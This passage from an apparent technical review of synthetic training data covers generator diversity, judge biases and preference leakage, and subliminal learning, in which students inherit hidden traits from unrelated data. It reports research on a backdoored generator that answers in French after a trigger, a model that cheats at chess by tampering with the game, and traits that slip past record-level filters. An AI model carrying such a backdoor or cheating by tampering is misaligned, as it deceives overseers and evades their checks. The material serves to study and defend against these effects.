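Changing the prompts adds variety that a filter can't. The researchers grouped the packaging ideas into clusters and found 17 or 18 in each of three runs, compared with 2, 14 and 17 for plain prompting. In one run, removing duplicates alone gave 9 clusters, while adding the changing prompts gave 19 even without the probability filter. These counts depend on the clustering settings, and plain prompting produced more clusters when the researchers allowed smaller ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more repetitive generator, the full method reduced the share of ideas rejected as duplicates from 30.1% to 11.0%, so the prompts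 also reduced wasted calls.

The probability filter makes the generated data less realistic. It would have rejected 852 of 1,000 ordinary packaging ideas, and 826 of the rejected ideas were not near-duplicates of anything. Losing obvious ideas may suit a company looking for inventions, but a corpus of customer requests should include obvious ones because most customers make obvious requests.

Lingo and Chhajer got mixed results when they trained small student models to sort ideas into categories. For packaging, the classifier's F1 score was 30.5% with the full method and 15.2% with plain prompting. For writing prompts, the full method scored 3.6% and plain prompting 15.0%. The researchers dropped categories with fewer than ten examples, and the varied ideas were spread over so many categories that few examples remained. In a comparison limited to the largest categories of exam questions,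 raising the similarity limit to 0.90 increased the number of training examples from 54 to 164 and the score from 12.7% to 44.9%. Plain prompting scored 83.8%, but each classifier was tested on examples from its own dataset, and repetitive questions are easier to classify. An independent test set would give a fairer comparison.

### Fine-tuning the generator on human data

A generator can also be too varied, so the most useful comparison is with the people whose text it should resemble. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two answers to the same question match:

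R = (chance that two model answers match) / (chance that two human answers match)

If people split evenly between yes and no, two of their answers match half the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so R is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. An R of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and an R below 1 means they are more varied.

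The researchers tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three models had a median R between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, R was within 10% of 1 for all four models on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move R further from 1. For the model that started near 1, R rose as high as 2.22 on one survey before falling back.

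They repeated the test on programming problems, comparing the structure of programs instead of looking for identical answers. Before fine-tuning, the four models' median R values were between 0.74 and 1.64. Two models wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four medians closer to 1.

A model can have an R of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If 90% of people say yes and 90% of the model's answers are no, the two sets of answers are equally varied, so R is 1. A developer should therefore also compare the answers themselves. Survey answers and short programs are simpler than dialogues, so a developer of a dialogue generator might need far more than 3,000 examples. If those examples are private conversations, training on them brings back the risk that the generator will reveal details about the people in them.

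## Biases and traits passed on from the generating model

A corpus can be as varied as human text and still contain the errors and biases of the model that wrote it. A reader can spot some of these, such as false statements, in a single record, but must compare many records to detect others, such as a political leaning. A model trained on the corpus can even acquire a trait from records that have no visible connection to that trait.

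### Errors, style and leanings

Student models learn a generator's mistakes along with its confident tone. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) measured such mistakes in user profiles, which developers can use as personas. Llama 3.3 70B read conversation histories, listed lasting facts about each user and gave each fact a confidence score. The researchers discarded facts that scored below 0.4, and three people checked 1,983 of the rest. They found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations came from real people rather than a generator. In over half of the cases they marked as uncertain, the model had generalised from too little evidence, for example by stating that a user was learning French after one translation request.

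All these errors had passed the model's own confidence check. In a small trial with 250 facts, a classifier trained on the human labels flagged the unsupported ones, and the model revised them. The share of facts that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

Style also passes to the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. A small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, versus 33% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to features such as style and format. A length filter like the one Banerjee and colleagues used can correct answer length, but not tone or layout.

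Political and social leanings are harder to notice in single answers. In Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments, most of the small models gave less varied answers than people did. A corpus of such answers would make members of each demographic group seem to agree more than they do. A developer can check for a political leaning by generating answers to thousands of paired prompts that differ only in the party or candidate, then comparing the answers' tone, length and refusal rate.

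### Caricatured personas and agreeable users

A persona can become a stereotype if the generator mentions its details everywhere, such as bees in an answer to a beekeeper's question about tax. Zhang and colleagues asked three people and five models whether facts about a user should affect the answer to a given prompt. The models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did. People also judged personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although model judges widely rated the personalised ones as better.

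The generated personas may be varied enough. The average distance between users' profiles was 0.65 to 0.71 in three generated datasets and 0.66 in an unfiltered sample of WildChat users. Only a subset of real users chosen for variety had a higher average, at 0.74.

Simulated users differ from real ones more clearly in how they behave. Liu and colleagues, whose judge rated generated conversations well above real ones, tried to restore the real mix of behaviour. Their program groups real dialogues by features such as persistence and politeness, then picks a group for each new dialogue, choosing common groups more often. On conversations about bookings and general knowledge, this reduced the divergence from real behaviour from 0.232 to 0.148. On one set based on Reddit discussions, it did no better than the best existing method, at 0.156. The method needs a sample of real dialogues, which a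 developer entering a new field may not have.

### Biases of the judge

A judge model adds its own biases when it labels preference pairs or filters records. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. In 55.4% of the comparisons, reversing the order changed which answer the judge chose.

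When the two answers swapped positions, the Gemma judge changed its verdict 78.8% of the time, which random errors alone can't explain. If a judge picks an answer with probability p whatever its position, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Any higher rate means that position itself affects the choice.

Shuffling the order of the answers stops position from consistently favouring one side, and taking several shuffled votes largely cancels its effect. But more votes don't remove a bias towards something in the text itself, such as length. Suppose a judge picks a longer but worse answer 70% of the time, whatever the order. A majority of 32 votes would then pick the worse answer almost 99% of the time, so the wrong label would look more certain.

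Judges also tend to favour their own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. Scoring against a rubric doesn't remove it either, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). On a health test and a coding test, self-preference grew with the length of the answer, possibly because long answers are harder to assess.

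The bias can extend to related models. In Awuni and colleagues' study, no model judged its own answers, but judges still favoured answers from their own family. To separate this preference from answer quality, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620, while the other judges gave them 0.544. This difference of 7.6 percentage points was the same for Yi, and across the four families it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better.

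Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

Other experiments found no such bias. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges from three model families showed no detectable preference for their own family. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list. These selections carry no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made them. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even if the label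 was false. Hiding names is therefore worthwhile, but in free text judges may still favour related models because of their style.

### Preference leakage

If a judge favours a generator's style, it may also favour students that learned that style. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They compared pairs of students trained on data from different generators, with each generator also serving as a judge. For each student, they calculated:

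excess = (W − A) / A

W is the student's win rate when its own generator is the judge, and A is the average of its win rates under the two judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own generator and 40% under the other, A is 50% and the excess, (W − A)/A, is 20%. The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses.

For students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% with Llama and Gemini. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so a shared generator and judge doesn't always inflate scores. The researchers then varied the relationship between generator and judge in the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison:

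| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it doesn't show which of them is closer to human opinion. Leakage increased with the share of generated data, and no minimum share was safe. Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the related model only labelled preference pairs for DPO.

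Judges could rarely recognise their own students' answers, and instructions to the judge did little to reduce the bias. In a test against human labels, a measure of biased errors rose from 17.8 to 18.3 after the researchers changed the judge's prompt. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

Using an unrelated judge is simpler, but it can be hard to tell which judges are unrelated, because developers often don't disclose whose data they trained on and organisations reuse one another's datasets. Unrelated judges can also share faults. In Zhang and colleagues' test of relevant facts, the five models agreed strongly with one another but less well with people. A mixed panel reduces bias towards one model family, but human labels are still necessary to find errors that all the judges make.

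### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a generator's trait from data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example with a hidden instruction that it loves owls. This model becomes the generator.
2. The generator continues lists of numbers. In other versions it writes code or step-by-step reasoning.
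3. Filters remove records in the wrong format and anything that refers to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining records, without the hidden instruction, and ask for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before, although its training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues could not find the trait by showing the data to judges or by putting the data in a model's prompt as examples. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the effect, so it depends on more than how often each number appears.

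Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits. They trained one generator to count letters in a text and had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, then removed anything about letters or spelling. The control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, with the same settings and random seed. Another generator had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A third cheated in a chess game that a player can win only by tampering with it.

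| Trait | Student's training data | Generator | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 everyday answers | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6%, control student |
| Answers in French after a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0%, same student with male names |
| Attempts to cheat at chess | 100,000 number sequences | nearly 100% | 58.3% | at most 7.3%, control students |

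The controls matter most for chess, because training on numbers might make any model behave worse. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary model, or from models with random changes to their activations, didn't cheat more often than the untrained model, which cheated in 10.9% of games.

The French and chess students learned from the generator's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. A developer who downloads a text corpus doesn't have these probabilities. The letter-counting student needed only text. A student trained on text alone needed 4.5 million sequences to learn the French backdoor, and at the end of training it answered in French after 8.5% of the female names. In a harder test, students had to predict the outputs of a random mathematical function that only the generator had learned. They learned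 part of the function from the probabilities but only the answer format from text.

### Why a shared base model matters

The transfer normally requires the generator and student to come from the same base model. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen letter-counting generator's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

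Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why the base model matters. The argument has three steps:

1. The generator and student start with the same parameters, and a small change d to those parameters gives the generator its trait.
2. This change also affects outputs unrelated to the trait. For a given prompt, the outputs change by about Jd, where J describes how strongly each parameter affects each output.
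3. The student's first training step brings its outputs closer to the generator's. For a squared-error loss, that step is proportional to JᵀJd. Its overlap with d is proportional to |Jd|², which can't be negative.

The student's parameters therefore move towards the generator's, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models start from different parameters, J differs between them and the argument no longer holds.

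Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its owl score is a + b, and its tendency to write high numbers is a. Giving the generator a preference for owls raises both parameters by 0.1, so its owl score rises by 0.2. A student that learns only to match the generator's numbers raises a by 0.1, so its owl score rises by 0.1. If the owl score were 2b − a instead, the generator's score would rise by 0.1 and the student's would fall by 0.1, even though the student's parameters had moved closer to the generator's. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that every trait transfers. It also covers only one small training step, while real training takes many.

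Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that students don't always need to start with all the same values as the generator. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, students could learn from a generator's responses to random noise even when their inner layers started with different values, but they failed if the output layer for digits didn't match. This result may not apply directly to language models, where one output layer produces both the related and unrelated text.

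Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside larger models. A hidden instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the generator's activations in a certain direction, and they found that training shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing the shift from the generator while it wrote the data prevented nearly all the transfer. Removing the student's shift eliminated more than half of the acquired behaviour. The method also helped predict which traits would transfer, since preferences didn't transfer at all for the four animals whose direction had no effect on the original model's stated preferences.

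A single direction doesn't explain every result. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a direction directly for the random function, and it matched the student on familiar inputs. On inputs between the training values, it explained only 11% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 29% for the student.

### Replications and limits

Hadley and Gultepe reproduced the effect in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with 30,000 number sequences. Adding random noise to the parameters that the generator and student shared made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections within the model carry the trait, rather than meaningful links such as one between cats and the number nine.

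Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). The amount depends on how the student is trained. Many experiments use low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones fixed. Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the parameters, but *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a replication on LessWrong, did find transfer with better settings and up to a million examples. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

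A trait can also pass from a judge to a student that never sees the judge's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge with a hidden animal preference score invented syllables or numbers written by small students. They compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. The judge's preference reached the student in 17 of 48 settings, but the effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, which is another reason to use an unrelated judge.

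Using a different base model for the student doesn't fully prevent traits from passing to it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. In the same work, students' sentiment towards political figures also changed. A general-purpose corpus has similarly broad prompts, so experiments with number sequences may understate the risk.

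The practical risk is uncertain because researchers deliberately gave most of these generators a strong trait, and Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know how much transfer occurs in commercial training. The risk is probably highest when a developer uses an earlier version of its own model as the generator. Olmo 3 learned mainly from DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose base models differ from its own, so visible inheritance of style and errors is a more immediate concern in its case.

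### What filters and audits can miss

Checks on single records can't find traits that exist only in the statistics of the whole corpus. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the size of the numbers carried the animal preference. Suppose a generator writes numbers above 500 52% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody could notice this in a record of ten numbers, but in 10,000 such records the shift would be more than 12 times the standard error. A program could easily detect it if the developer tested that statistic and had comparable data from a generator without the trait. Even then, the shift might not reveal what the trait is, since changing "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's instruction left most of the number preferences in place.

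Filters can themselves introduce a trait. One method scores pairs of human-written answers by how much a hidden instruction strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer:

score = log [P(chosen | instruction) / P(rejected | instruction)] − log [P(chosen) / P(rejected)]

The LessWrong replication kept the highest-scoring 5% of pairs for an instruction about owls and trained a student on them with DPO. The student's preference for owls increased, even though no model wrote the answers. A judge with an unknown preference might have a similar effect when it selects a small part of a large corpus, even if every record it keeps is good.

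Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, examines the dataset as a whole, searching for the hidden instruction that makes the records most likely under the base model. It first optimises a list of numbers in place of the instruction, then has the model express those numbers in words and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best existing method. SALVE sometimes found the trait even when ordinary training hadn't passed it to a student. It was less reliable when the generator's trait came from a change to its activations instead of an instruction.

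Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for unknown traits by having one generator write datasets for several different tasks. They train a separate student on each dataset and record how its parameters change. Skills should vary between tasks, while a hidden trait should change every student in much the same way. The method therefore favours changes with a large average and a small variance:

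trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change

S measures how the changes vary between students. Suppose a coding skill has an average change of 3 and a variance of 6, while a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1. If the two vary independently, dividing by the variance gives 0.5 for the skill and 10 for the trait. Researchers can then exaggerate the resulting direction in a model, see what behaviour appears, and remove the direction if necessary. In tests with animal preferences, removing it suppressed the trait with almost no loss of skill. But the method always returns some direction, so people still have to decide whether it represents an unwanted trait.

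### Training a student as a test

A more direct test is to fine-tune a student on part of the corpus and compare its behaviour with that of a control. Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting experiment is a good template because its two students differed only in which model had answered the prompts. Developers rarely have a version of the generator known to be clean, so they can train the control on answers from an unrelated generator instead, but some differences will then come from that generator's own style and errors.

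The test student should come from the same base model as the final student. A small model from another family takes less compute to train, but it could miss a trait completely, as the Nemotron student did. If the final model is too large for repeated tests, a low-rank adapter on the same base model is a reasonable compromise, since adapters acquired traits from far fewer sequences of numbers than full fine-tuning needed.

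Researchers should measure the probabilities of answers as well as the answers themselves. In one run of the LessWrong replication, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand training steps, although the probability of "cat" was already rising steadily. The sampling method excluded unlikely tokens, so the change did not show up in the answers.

The number of test questions also matters. If a trait raises the rate of some answer from 1% to 3%, the difference is about one standard error with 100 answers from each student and about three with 1,000. Students trained the same way can differ widely. The three students with the French backdoor responded to between 15.0% and 38.8% of female names, so one student isn't enough to estimate the size of an effect.

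The hardest part of testing a student for inherited traits is choosing the questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits similar to the generator's also become more likely in the student, so questions about a general area may reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for. But a broad set of questions produces more false alarms. Testing 100 independent behaviours at a 5% significance level will produce about five apparent differences even if the corpus has no effect. Repeating the test on those five with new students and questions would eliminate most false alarms.

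Some methods can identify acquired traits without relying on the right test questions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) does this by comparing the student's parameter changes with directions that represent words in the base model, without access to the training data. Such methods can suggest what to test. A backdoor may still go unnoticed, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger may never include it in a test. The French student, for example, behaved normally in every test without a female name.
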